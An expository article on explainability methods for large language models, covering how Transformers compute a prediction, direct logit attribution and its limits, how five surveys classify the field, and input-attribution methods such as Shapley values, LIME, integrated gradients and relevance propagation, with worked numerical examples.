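# Explainability for large language models: methods, uses and limits

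## What a Transformer computes and what counts as explaining it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Explainability research tries to say, in terms a person can follow, why the model assigns those probabilities. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, give two reasons for doing this. Users need a basis for deciding how far to trust an answer, and developers need a way to find unintended biases and faults.

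With an open model, anyone can print every number the computation produces. Even a short prompt produces millions of them, and none is labeled with its meaning. An explanation has to leave out nearly all of these numbers and still be right about what it keeps. Almost all current language models share one architecture, the Transformer, so this section starts with what a Transformer does with a prompt. The example throughout is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which a competent model continues with "Paris".

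### From the prompt to a probability

Before the network runs, a tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the blog post *interpreting GPT*. In Ministral-3-8B, an open model that He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied in *Sparse Readout Prism*, "Eiffel" takes up three tokens ("E", "iff" and "el"), so the whole prompt is ten tokens long. A learned table maps each token to a vector, called its embedding.

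From then on the model keeps one vector per position, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If x(l) is the vector that enters layer l at some position, the layer computes

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention + MLP

The attention block takes x(l) as input. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a small feed-forward network, takes the sum of x(l) and the attention block's output.

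Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head at position i compares its own vector with the vector at every position j up to and including i, and turns the comparisons into weights a(i,j) that sum to one. It then adds up transformed copies of those vectors in proportion to the weights:

head output at i = Σ a(i,j) · x(j) W, summed over all j ≤ i

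*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two pairs of learned matrices in an attention head. One pair determines where the head takes information from, and the other, multiplied together as W above, determines what it copies.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activations of the layer's neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each weighted by its neuron's activation. Some researchers interpret MLP layers as memories, in which a neuron detects a pattern and outputs information associated with it.

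The condition j ≤ i prevents attention heads at "Eiffel Tower" from using "in the city of", so the vectors there are the same whatever text follows. The prediction comes from the vector at the last token, "of". Whatever the model has stored about the tower must therefore reach that position through attention heads, either directly or through the tokens in between.

After the final layer L, the model compares the vector at "of" with one learned vector w(v) for each token v in the vocabulary. Together these vectors form the unembedding matrix. The dot product is the token's logit, a score that can take any value:

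z(v) = x(L) · w(v)

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over every token u

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 6 for "Paris", 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "the". The exponentials are about 403, 20 and 7, so "Paris" gets a probability of 0.94. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them, and a lead of 3 over "Rome" always makes "Paris" about twenty times as likely. The post *recall and regurgitation in gpt2* gives a measured probability of about 0.93 for "Paris" in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, on the near-identical prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of".

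### Splitting the output into contributions

Every layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector at "of" is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP layer at that position. Because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the logit of "Paris" splits into one term per component. Each term is the amount by which that component raised or lowered the logit. Researchers call this decomposition direct logit attribution. The numbers below are again invented and add up to the logits used above.

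| Component | Adds to "Paris" | Adds to "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that copies from "Eiffel Tower" | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Head that copies from "city of" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| MLP layers | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Embedding and everything else | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Logit | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

How important a head seems depends on which outputs are compared. The head that copies from "city of" raises the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, so it contributes nothing to the model's preference for Paris over Rome, but it is important in explaining why the model named a city at all.

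The sum leaves out one step. Before the unembedding, and before each attention and MLP block as well, the model applies layer normalisation:

LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x, and γ and β are learned. One can fold the subtraction of the mean, γ and β into the neighbouring weight matrices, but not the division by σ. All components together determine σ, so removing one of them rescales the contributions of all the others. Suppose that σ is 2 in the example and that, before the division, the "Eiffel Tower" head supplies 5 of a total of 12. The head then contributes 2.5 to the logit of "Paris", which is 6. If removing the head also lowers σ to 1.6, the logit becomes 7 / 1.6, or about 4.4, so it drops by about 1.6 rather than 2.5.

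Most researchers hold σ at the value it had in the original run and treat the result as an approximation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error of this approximation in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. On 1,000 text sequences, they compared each head's attributed contribution in GPT-2 Small with its true effect, meaning the change after subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalising again. The two differed on average by 49 per cent of the size of the true effect. They then replaced σ with a constant, one normalisation block at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step. This reduced the error to zero and raised the model's prediction loss only slightly. The same procedure worked on all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. State-of-the-art models still use normalisation, and some add a further obstacle. Gemma-4,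 as He and colleagues note, passes its logits through another nonlinear function.

Even an exact split assigns credit only for the last step. Imagine a model with two layers, each reduced to a single head with fixed attention weights, so that the heads act as matrices A and B and the unembedding as U. Multiplying out gives

output = xU + xAU + xBU + xABU

The last term passes through both heads, but direct logit attribution credits it entirely to B, which wrote it into the final vector. Later components can also cancel what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents such erasure in a four-layer Transformer. A head whose output a later layer erases still receives a large score, and the later layer receives a large score of the opposite sign, although the pair had no effect on the prediction. Direct logit attribution correctly splits up the final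 vector, but identifying causes requires experiments on the running model.

### What an explanation can be about

"Why did the model answer Paris?" can be a request for quite different things, depending on the object one wants to have explained.

| Object | The question for the running example |
|---|---|
| A single output | Which words of the prompt raised the probability of "Paris"? |
| The information in a state | Can one read "France" off the vector at "Tower" in a middle layer? |
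| The mechanism | Which heads and MLP layers produce the answer, and in what order? |
| The training data | Which documents in the training data made "Paris" the likely continuation? |

An answer to one of these questions may not help answer another. A developer who knows that "Eiffel" mattered to the output still does not know which weights to change, and a list of training documents does not identify any attention heads.

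Explanations also differ in scope. Zhao and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns the model's prediction for one input, and global if it concerns how the model works overall. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, treat "global" and "mechanistic" as synonyms. Keeping the terms separate is better, because an explanation can trace the mechanism behind a single answer, which makes it local, or describe what information the model contains about European capitals in general without tracing the mechanism, which makes it global.

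Nearly all explainability methods for language models are post-hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to an existing model that wasn't built to be readable. The alternative is interpretability by design. In a linear regression or a small decision tree, the rule that produces the output is short enough to read, and a few groups have tried to train Transformers that are partly readable in the same way.

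Researchers do not agree on how to use "interpretability" and "explainability". Atakishiyev and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for models that a person can understand without further processing, and "explainability" for the secondary methods needed to understand other models. Zhao and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. Ferrando and colleagues use "interpretability" for methods that are plainly post-hoc. Here, "explainability" covers the whole subject, and "interpretability" appears only in "interpretability by design" and "mechanistic interpretability", the established name for attempts to reverse-engineer a network into components with known functions.

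How much a result can prove also depends on whether the experiment observes a run or intervenes in it. He and colleagues took the vector at each layer of Ministral-3-8B, applied the model's own unembedding to it as if the layer were the last, and noted the top-scoring token. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the top token at the final "of" is "city" from layer 19 to layer 24 and "Paris" from layer 25 on, except at layer 32. This is an observation, because it records a run without changing it. It shows that the vector already favours "Paris" at layer 25, but not that later layers use this. An intervention changes part of the run and measures the effect. In the GPT-2 XL experiment above, adding random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel" cut the probability of "Paris" from about 0.93 to about 0.1, so the answer does depend on that word. Interventions have a weakness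 too, since noised embeddings are unlike any input in the training data and the results vary with the strength of the noise.

### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other, because people judge plausibility by what they know about the world, while faithfulness depends on what happens inside the model.

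*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examined prompts like the running example in Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, and found that the correct token wins because many separate contributions add up on it. Many of these contributions would not yield the correct answer alone. Some heads copy facts about the subject to the last position whatever the question is. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads respond to the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, such as a range of cities, almost regardless of the subject. Some heads do both, and the MLP layers also raise the scores of answers of the right type. This differs from the explanation that the model worked out that the question asks for a city, looked up the location of the Eiffel Tower and returned the one fact that fits. Most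 readers would accept that explanation, since it matches how a person might answer and everything it implies about the tower is true.

If that is how the model arrives at "Paris", explaining the answer as a single look-up is plausible but unfaithful. Under that explanation, "basketball" should get no support when the question is about a country. It does get support, which helps to explain why predictable kinds of wrong answer appear among the model's top candidates. The additive account also calls for caution because it relies heavily on direct logit attribution, which has the weaknesses described above, although Chughtai and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the main relation heads and found no average loss of performance. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

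This problem especially affects explanations that a model writes about itself. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that training on next-token prediction rewards plausible text, and that a verbal explanation is also generated text rather than a log of the computation. How convincing an explanation sounds is therefore no evidence that it is faithful, and faithfulness must be tested separately.

What there is to explain also depends on how developers trained the model. A base model has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, and the running example suits it because the whole behaviour is one prediction. Developers turn a base model into an assistant model by training it further on example instructions and responses and on human preferences between answers. An assistant model's output is a reply of many tokens, and one may want to explain its tone or a refusal as much as a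 fact. Developers give a reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, additional training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token still comes from the computation described above, but the steps become part of the input for all later tokens and can therefore influence the answer. They can also look like an explanation of the answer, but whether they are a faithful one is an open question.

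## How the surveys divide the field

Some surveys of explainability classify the steps that a reasoning model writes out as a method of explanation, while others classify them as one more behaviour to explain. Such differences arise because the surveys sort the field by different principles, and a reader who knows only one survey can easily mistake its categories for properties of the methods. Five surveys published between 2023 and 2026 show the range of choices.

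Five methods are useful for comparing the surveys. Integrated gradients scores each input token by adding up how sensitive the output is to that token as the input moves gradually from an uninformative reference to the real prompt. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. In causal tracing, they corrupt the input and then restore single activations from a clean run to see which ones bring the answer back. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. Chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.

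### Sorting by the kind of model

Zhao and colleagues divide the field by how people adapt a model to a task. In the fine-tuning paradigm, developers take a pre-trained model such as BERT, usually with no more than a billion parameters, add a few layers on top and train it on labelled examples of one task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In the prompting paradigm, a larger model receives the task as text. Zhao and colleagues separate local from global explanations within fine-tuning, and base models from assistant models within prompting.

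The division makes sense because researchers need to explain different things about fine-tuned and prompted models. A fine-tuned classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, so they can ask which words moved it towards "positive". With a prompted model, they may ask how it picks up a task from a few examples, or what training on instructions adds to pre-training. Zhao and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment in which training on 1,000 selected instructions was enough to turn LLaMA-65B into a capable assistant, which suggests that nearly all of an assistant's knowledge comes from pre-training. They also argue that explanations of single examples become "much less meaningful" once a model relies on reasoning.

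The methods do not fit this division neatly. Zhao and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability, including causal tracing, under fine-tuning, although the tracing experiments used GPT models that had not been adapted to a task. The same part of the survey covers circuit analysis in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and estimates of how training examples influence models with up to 52 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues do say that researchers also widely apply global techniques from the fine-tuning paradigm to prompted models, but a reader who went by the headings alone would think that causal tracing belonged to an older generation of models.

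*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts methods by model architecture. Encoder-only models such as BERT use the text on both sides of a word to compute its vector. Decoder-only models such as GPT use only the text before it. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 have one part that processes the input and another that generates the output. This difference matters for explanation because the vector at "Tower" can contain information from the later words "in the city of" in BERT but not in GPT-2. If a probe seemed to find the question about location at "Tower" in GPT-2, it could not be getting it from the prompt.

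Their overview table lists 24 methods, eight for each architecture, but this even split does not match current practice. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers only decoder-only models because most state-of-the-art systems are of this type. The newest model in the decoder-only third of the 2025 table is GPT-3.5. Sorting by architecture also separates related work, since feature attribution appears under all three headings and classifier probing under two. A less prominent column, which records whether a method needs access to the model's internals, may be more useful in practice because it shows whether people outside the company that built a closed model can use the method.

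### Sorting by question or by use

*From Understanding to Utilization* (Luo and Specia, 2024) organises explainability methods into local and global analysis. Local analysis covers scoring input tokens and studying attention and MLP blocks. Global analysis covers probing and mechanistic interpretability, in which the survey includes circuits, causal tracing and the "vocabulary lens", which uses the unembedding matrix to read intermediate vectors. The survey then groups the uses of explainability into model editing, capability enhancement and controllable generation, and links most uses to an analysis that prompted them.

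One of these links concerns long texts. To save memory, some systems let the attention heads use only the most recent tokens, but their output gets much worse once the opening tokens drop out. Studies of attention had shown that heads place a large share of their weight on the first few tokens. StreamingLLM therefore keeps those tokens along with the recent ones, and it handles very long texts stably without retraining.

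Other methods have a weaker link to explainability. Luo and Specia aim to cover methods "specifically designed with a strong foundation in model explainability", yet they include SERAC, an editor that stores corrections outside the model and passes relevant questions to a second model. SERAC leaves the original model unchanged, so it would work just as well even if every account of that model's internals were wrong.

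*Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the field by use into ten strategies. Seven of them use explanations to improve language models. Developers can diagnose a model through its predictions, its components or its training samples, check its trustworthiness, write two kinds of explainable prompt, or produce training data for smaller models. The other three use language models to improve explanations, for example by having them turn numerical scores into plain language or stand in for human judges.

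Wu and colleagues complain that researchers often stop once they have produced and visualised an explanation. They ask which older attribution methods still work when the output is a paragraph rather than a label. They judge that methods based on perturbing the input or on gradients extend fairly easily, but that methods that fit a simple, readable model around one input do not, because few readable models can generate text. However, a list of uses puts unlike things together. Attribution scores describe what a model did, while a prompt enriched with outside knowledge may improve the answer without showing how the model reached it.

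Zhang and colleagues arrange their survey as a pipeline. They define five kinds of object inside a model, from token embeddings to the features of sparse autoencoders, then six families of methods for locating the objects responsible for a behaviour and three for steering the model through them. The last stage lists applications to alignment, capability and efficiency. They also rate how far each locating method supports causal claims, with probing rated weak, gradient methods moderate, and causal attribution and circuit discovery strong. The local/global division does not capture this difference, since Luo and Specia's global part contains both probing, which only observes a run, and causal tracing, which intervenes in one. The pipeline is of little use, however, to someone who wants to know the reason for an answer and does not intend to change the model.

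The table shows where the five methods belong in each scheme. Italics mark a placement that follows from a survey's category definitions, whether or not the survey discusses the method.

| Method | Zhao and colleagues | Luo and Specia | Wu and colleagues | Palikhe and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Fine-tuning, local | Local | Diagnosis through predictions | *Feature attribution, any architecture* | Locating, by gradients |
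| Probing | Fine-tuning, global | Global | *Diagnosis through components* | Encoder-only and encoder-decoder | Locating, by probing |
| Causal tracing | Fine-tuning, global | Global | *Diagnosis through components* | Decoder-only, local (as part of ROME) | Locating, by causal attribution |
| Sparse autoencoders | Cited but not described | Absent | *Diagnosis through components* | Not in the overview table | Source of objects to locate and steer |
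| Chain of thought | Prompting | Absent | Explainable prompts | Decoder-only, local | Behaviour to analyse or steer |

### Is causal tracing local or global?

Two surveys in the table contradict each other on which methods are local and which are global. Luo and Specia call causal tracing global, while Palikhe and colleagues call ROME local, although it is an editing method that uses causal tracing to decide which weights to change. Palikhe and colleagues also label ACDC, a procedure that searches for circuits automatically, as local, whereas Luo and Specia call circuit discovery global.

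A single causal trace is local by Luo and Specia's definition because it explains one prediction for one input. Applied to the Eiffel Tower prompt, it gives each layer and token position a score for how much restoring the activation there helped the model answer "Paris". However, the results that Luo and Specia reproduce are averages over many factual statements. Their general conclusion, that MLP layers in the middle of the model matter most at the last token of the subject, depends on this averaging.

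Prompts differ in length and wording, so averaging causal traces across them requires deciding which token positions correspond, such as the last token of the subject. Averaging also hides variation. Suppose that restoring one MLP output in a model raises the probability of the right answer by 30 percentage points on each of ten prompts. In a second model, it raises the probability by 60 points on five prompts and has no effect on the other five. The average is 30 points in both models, but no prompt in the second model shows a 30-point effect. Anyone making a global claim from causal traces therefore needs to report the spread as well as the mean.

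Other methods can also be both local and global. Integrated gradients scores the tokens of one input, so it is the standard example of a local method. But Zhao and colleagues report a study that applied it to trained classifiers and concluded that the classifiers rely on shortcuts instead of complex reasoning, which is a claim about the models in general. Researchers train a probe on many examples but can then apply it to a single activation. Zhang and colleagues describe probes that flag a faulty step in one chain of reasoning. Palikhe and colleagues label one probing method local, another global and a third both.

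Part of the trouble is how Luo and Specia define the two terms. They use local analysis to mean explaining individual predictions, and global analysis to mean explaining the knowledge or linguistic properties that a model's activations encode. These categories overlap, since a trace of one prompt concerns both an individual prediction and the activations behind it. Their own sorting runs into this problem, because they mention under both headings work that interprets weights without running the model on any input, although such work cannot explain an individual prediction.

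Scope is therefore better treated as a property of a claim than of a method. Scope also has more than two levels. Zhang and colleagues point out that a circuit depends on the behaviour researchers choose, how they measure success and which pair of inputs they contrast. A circuit for completing sentences about capitals would cover more than an explanation of one answer but less than an account of how the model works overall.

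### What the surveys leave out

Luo and Specia do not discuss sparse autoencoders, and their only remark on explanations that models write about themselves is that it remains unclear whether these help people understand a model's reasoning. They say little about self-explanation partly because they focus on base models, and fluent self-explanation is mainly a skill of assistant models. Anthropic published an influential study of sparse autoencoders only in late 2023, and Zhao and colleagues cite it without describing the method. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues treated the features of sparse autoencoders as one of five basic kinds of object, alongside neurons and attention heads, so someone who read only the earlier surveys would miss a large part of current work.

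The surveys differ more in what they take chain of thought to be than in how much they cover it. Palikhe and colleagues list it as a method of explanation in the same table as ROME. Wu and colleagues treat it as a way of writing explainable prompts. Zhang and colleagues treat written reasoning mainly as behaviour that researchers can analyse and alter, for instance by adding a vector to the activations that makes a model go back and correct itself more often. Zhao and colleagues discuss several roles, including a prompting technique whose effects need explaining and an explanation whose faithfulness needs testing. Their treatment is the safest, because they report experiments from 2023 in which the written steps did not reflect the computation.

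The surveys also cover training data unevenly. Zhao and colleagues have a category for the influence of individual training examples, and so do Wu and colleagues, who criticise Luo and Specia for lacking one. None of the six families of locating methods in Zhang and colleagues' pipeline traces an output back to training documents, and neither does any of the 24 methods in Palikhe and colleagues' table. Someone who relied on the last two surveys could easily overlook the question of which documents made "Paris" the likely answer.

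### Diagnosis and intervention

Zhang and colleagues object that earlier surveys of applied work, including Luo and Specia's, often blur the distinction between diagnostic tools and techniques of intervention. They use "intervention" to mean changing a model to get different behaviour. This is narrower than the experimental sense, in which a researcher changes a run only to learn what the answer depends on.

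The complaint is only partly fair. Luo and Specia discuss analysis and use in separate parts of their survey, but they blur the two within individual cases. For example, they report that certain attention heads in late layers copy false information from earlier examples in the prompt, and that removing these heads improves the model's answers. Removing the heads is both evidence that they cause errors and a way to improve the answers. Luo and Specia list it among the uses without separating these two roles.

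Zhang and colleagues face the same difficulty. They acknowledge that scaling or replacing activations to steer a model is "mechanically similar" to doing so to measure causal effects, and they distinguish the two by purpose. They put one study of clinical text in both categories. Its researchers replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with one associated with men. The model then wrote "Mr." instead of "Ms." and changed its answer on whether the patient was at risk of depression from yes to no. Zhang and colleagues present this as steering, but elsewhere they class the study's use of activation patching as a way of locating demographic information.

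Distinguishing methods by purpose is still useful because the purpose determines what counts as success. A diagnosis succeeds if a controlled change alters the output as predicted. Steering also requires the change to work on new prompts and leave the model's other abilities intact. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare steering methods, but not locating methods, by their side effects.

### Where the surveys agree

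All five surveys treat explanation as a way to understand models and to find faults in them or improve them. They also agree that computing requirements limit which methods people can use. The usual example for attribution is SHAP, which scores each input word by its average effect across combinations of the other words. The number of combinations grows exponentially with input length. Zhang and colleagues note that causal attribution typically requires a separate run for each component tested.

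The surveys also broadly agree on what some kinds of evidence cannot show. Zhao and colleagues, Palikhe and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all warn that a probe may succeed because of what it learned in its own training. Zhao and colleagues describe a long and unresolved dispute about attention weights, which once looked like ready-made explanations, and Palikhe and colleagues warn that explanations based on attention alone can mislead.

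These agreements are weaker evidence than five separate judgements would be. Zhao and colleagues' survey and *Usable XAI* share four authors. Luo and Specia cite Zhao and colleagues repeatedly, and use almost the same words as they do to state a standard objection to perturbation methods, that these methods treat input words as independent of one another.

The surveys also call for better ways to evaluate explanations, but they do not always agree on what an existing test measures. In one common test, researchers delete the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and record how much the output changes. Zhao and colleagues classify this as a test of faithfulness, while Luo and Specia classify it as a test of plausibility. Faithfulness is the better description, because the test measures the model's response, not whether people find the explanation convincing.

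## Attributing an output to its inputs

An attribution gives each input token a score for its contribution to an output. The output must be a single number, such as the probability of "Paris" or the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Attribution methods often give different scores for the same output, usually because they measure different kinds of contribution rather than because one of them is wrong.

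The scores can be far apart, as with the two-word film review "not bad". In this invented example, a classifier gives these probabilities that the review is positive, depending on which words are present.

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.30 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not bad" | 0.80 |

Either word alone makes the review look worse, but together they make it look better.

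### Removing words

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which scores each word by how much the probability falls when the model runs without it. Without "not", the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.10, so "not" scores 0.70. Without "bad", it falls to 0.30, so "bad" scores 0.50. The scores add up to 1.20, although the probability for the full review is only 0.30 higher than for the empty one.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, do add up to 0.30. A word's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the probability when the words are added one at a time, in every possible order. If "not" comes first, it lowers the probability by 0.20 and "bad" then raises it by 0.50. If "bad" comes first, it lowers the probability by 0.40 and "not" then raises it by 0.70. The averages are 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad".

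Leave-one-out and Shapley values differ in how they credit the joint effect of the two words. The words' separate effects, −0.20 and −0.40, would lower the score from 0.50 to −0.10, but the full review scores 0.80, so the combination adds 0.90. Leave-one-out credits the full 0.90 to each word, because removing either one removes the joint effect. Shapley values credit half of it to each. The leave-one-out score shows how the score would change without "bad". The Shapley value of 0.05 is the word's share of the credit, and its small size does not mean that the word hardly matters.

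For n tokens, the Shapley value of token i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other tokens, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They prove that only these additive scores meet three conditions. The scores and a base value must add up to the model's output. A feature that is missing from the input must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall.

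The uniqueness proof determines how to divide the credit only once someone has chosen how to remove words. One can delete a word, replace its embedding with zeros, or average the model's output over words that could have taken its place. Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output given the remaining features, which they usually have to approximate. The choice can change the Shapley values even when the model stays the same. If averaging over possible first words, instead of deleting "not", raises the score of "bad" alone from 0.10 to 0.20, the Shapley values become 0.20 and 0.10.

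LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates the model around one input with a linear model that a person can read. It removes random sets of words, runs the original model on each altered text z, and gives each word a coefficient so as to minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the original model's output, g(z) is the linear model's prediction, and π(z) is larger for texts closer to the original. Limiting the number of words with non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short.

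Suppose π halves with each word removed from "not bad". Fitting the linear model to all four versions gives 0.40 for "not" and 0.20 for "bad", which differs from the results of both other methods. The linear model also predicts 0.70 for the full review instead of 0.80, because it has no term for the two words' joint effect. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. Lundberg and Lee show that the same regression returns Shapley values under a different choice of π, which forces the linear model to be exact for the full and the empty input.

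LIME relies on random samples, so its scores can vary from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Even a rough attribution can expose a serious fault that accuracy alone does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

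Methods that remove words may also produce texts unlike anything in the training data. Zhao and colleagues report that some models stay confident even when the remaining words make no sense. A word that the model relied on in the original text can then score close to zero because the model responds badly to the altered text.

### Following the gradient

Gradient methods need access to the model's internals, but they don't require removing any of the input. The gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each number in the embedding. The gradient-times-input method multiplies each sensitivity by the corresponding number and adds up the products to get one score per token.

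This fails when the output has levelled off. Imagine a model with a single input x whose output equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x scores zero, although raising it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, the method proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), solves this by collecting gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

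IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα, for α from 0 to 1

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

The review shows how these methods relate to removing words. Suppose that one could fade each word in gradually, with a and b running from 0 to 1 for "not" and "bad", and that the probability were

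f(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.2a − 0.4b + 0.9ab

This matches the four values in the table. At a = b = 1, gradient times input gives 0.70 and 0.50, the same as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients from a = b = 0 gives 0.25 and 0.05, the same as Shapley values. The agreement is exact only because this function is simple. In a real network, the output can rise and fall in complicated ways between the baseline and the input, and the methods in each pair give different values.

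The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the text "bad" instead of the empty text, integrated gradients gives 0.70 to "not" and nothing to "bad", since only "not" differs between the baseline and the review. Both results are correct, but one explains why the review scores higher than no text and the other why it scores higher than "bad". A black picture is a common baseline for images, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a vector of zeros for text. Zhao and colleagues point out that there are no clear criteria for choosing one. They add that a straight line between the baseline and the input suits word embeddings poorly. Words occupy separate points in the embedding space, so most points on the line do not correspond to any text.

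Uniqueness proofs don't decide between the methods because they start from different axioms. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies one set of axioms, while Lundberg and Lee prove the same about Shapley values for another set. When choosing a method, it is more helpful to ask which comparison to make than which axioms sound reasonable.

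### Passing relevance backwards

Decomposition methods follow the computation itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides its value among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, and continues down to the input tokens. If R(j) is the relevance of neuron j and R(i←j) is the part that it passes down to neuron i, then

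R(j) = Σ R(i←j), summed over every neuron i in the layer below

so no relevance appears or disappears on the way. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each neuron supplied. If neuron j has a relevance of 0.8 and received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, they get 0.6 and 0.2. Inputs that nearly cancel cause trouble. If neuron j received 3 and −2, the same rule assigns 2.4 and −1.6, which are both much larger than the relevance being divided. Practical versions therefore use modified rules.

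Two networks can give the same output for every input and still receive different relevance scores if they compute it differently inside, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. This is a defect if the scores are supposed to describe how the output responds to the input. It can be an advantage for someone interested in the mechanism, because networks with different internals have different mechanisms. Lundberg and Lee point out that the method amounts to comparing every neuron with an activation of zero, which is a hidden baseline.

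Transformers need additional rules because an attention head multiplies vectors by weights that also depend on the input. The rules must therefore divide relevance between the two factors of a product. AttnLRP, a 2024 version of relevance propagation, adds rules for these products and for the softmax, and computes scores for all tokens in a single backward pass.

A related family of methods works forwards and splits vectors instead of scores. Luo and Specia describe the idea as writing the vector x(i) at each position and layer as a sum with one part for each input token:

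x(i) = Σ x(i←k), summed over all input tokens k

The length of the part x(i←k) serves as the score of token k. Attention preserves the sum of these parts if we treat the attention weights as fixed, because the head only adds up transformed vectors. The nonlinear function in the MLP layers does not preserve it, and many earlier methods left those layers out. DecompX (2023) approximates this function linearly around the activations of the current run, which lets it carry the separate parts through every layer to the output. The accuracy of its scores depends on how close that approximation is.

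### Are attention weights explanations?

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights can serve as attributions. Its experiments mainly used recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, then combine the resulting vectors with a single attention layer.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance if they explain a prediction. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradients, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged about 0.37 for IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better on nearly every dataset. When the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation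 between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 for both the reviews and the posts. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into each vector before attention is applied, so the weight on a position isn't a weight on that word alone.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found these experiments convincing but objected to the other premise, that very different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace had shown that they often do not. In one negative film review, the model attended most to "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that favoured "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01, and they argued that the two words could not both be responsible for it. Across their datasets, they could often shuffle the weights at random with little effect on the prediction. An exception was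 recognising diabetes from hospital records, where moving attention away from the few decisive words changed the positive predictions.

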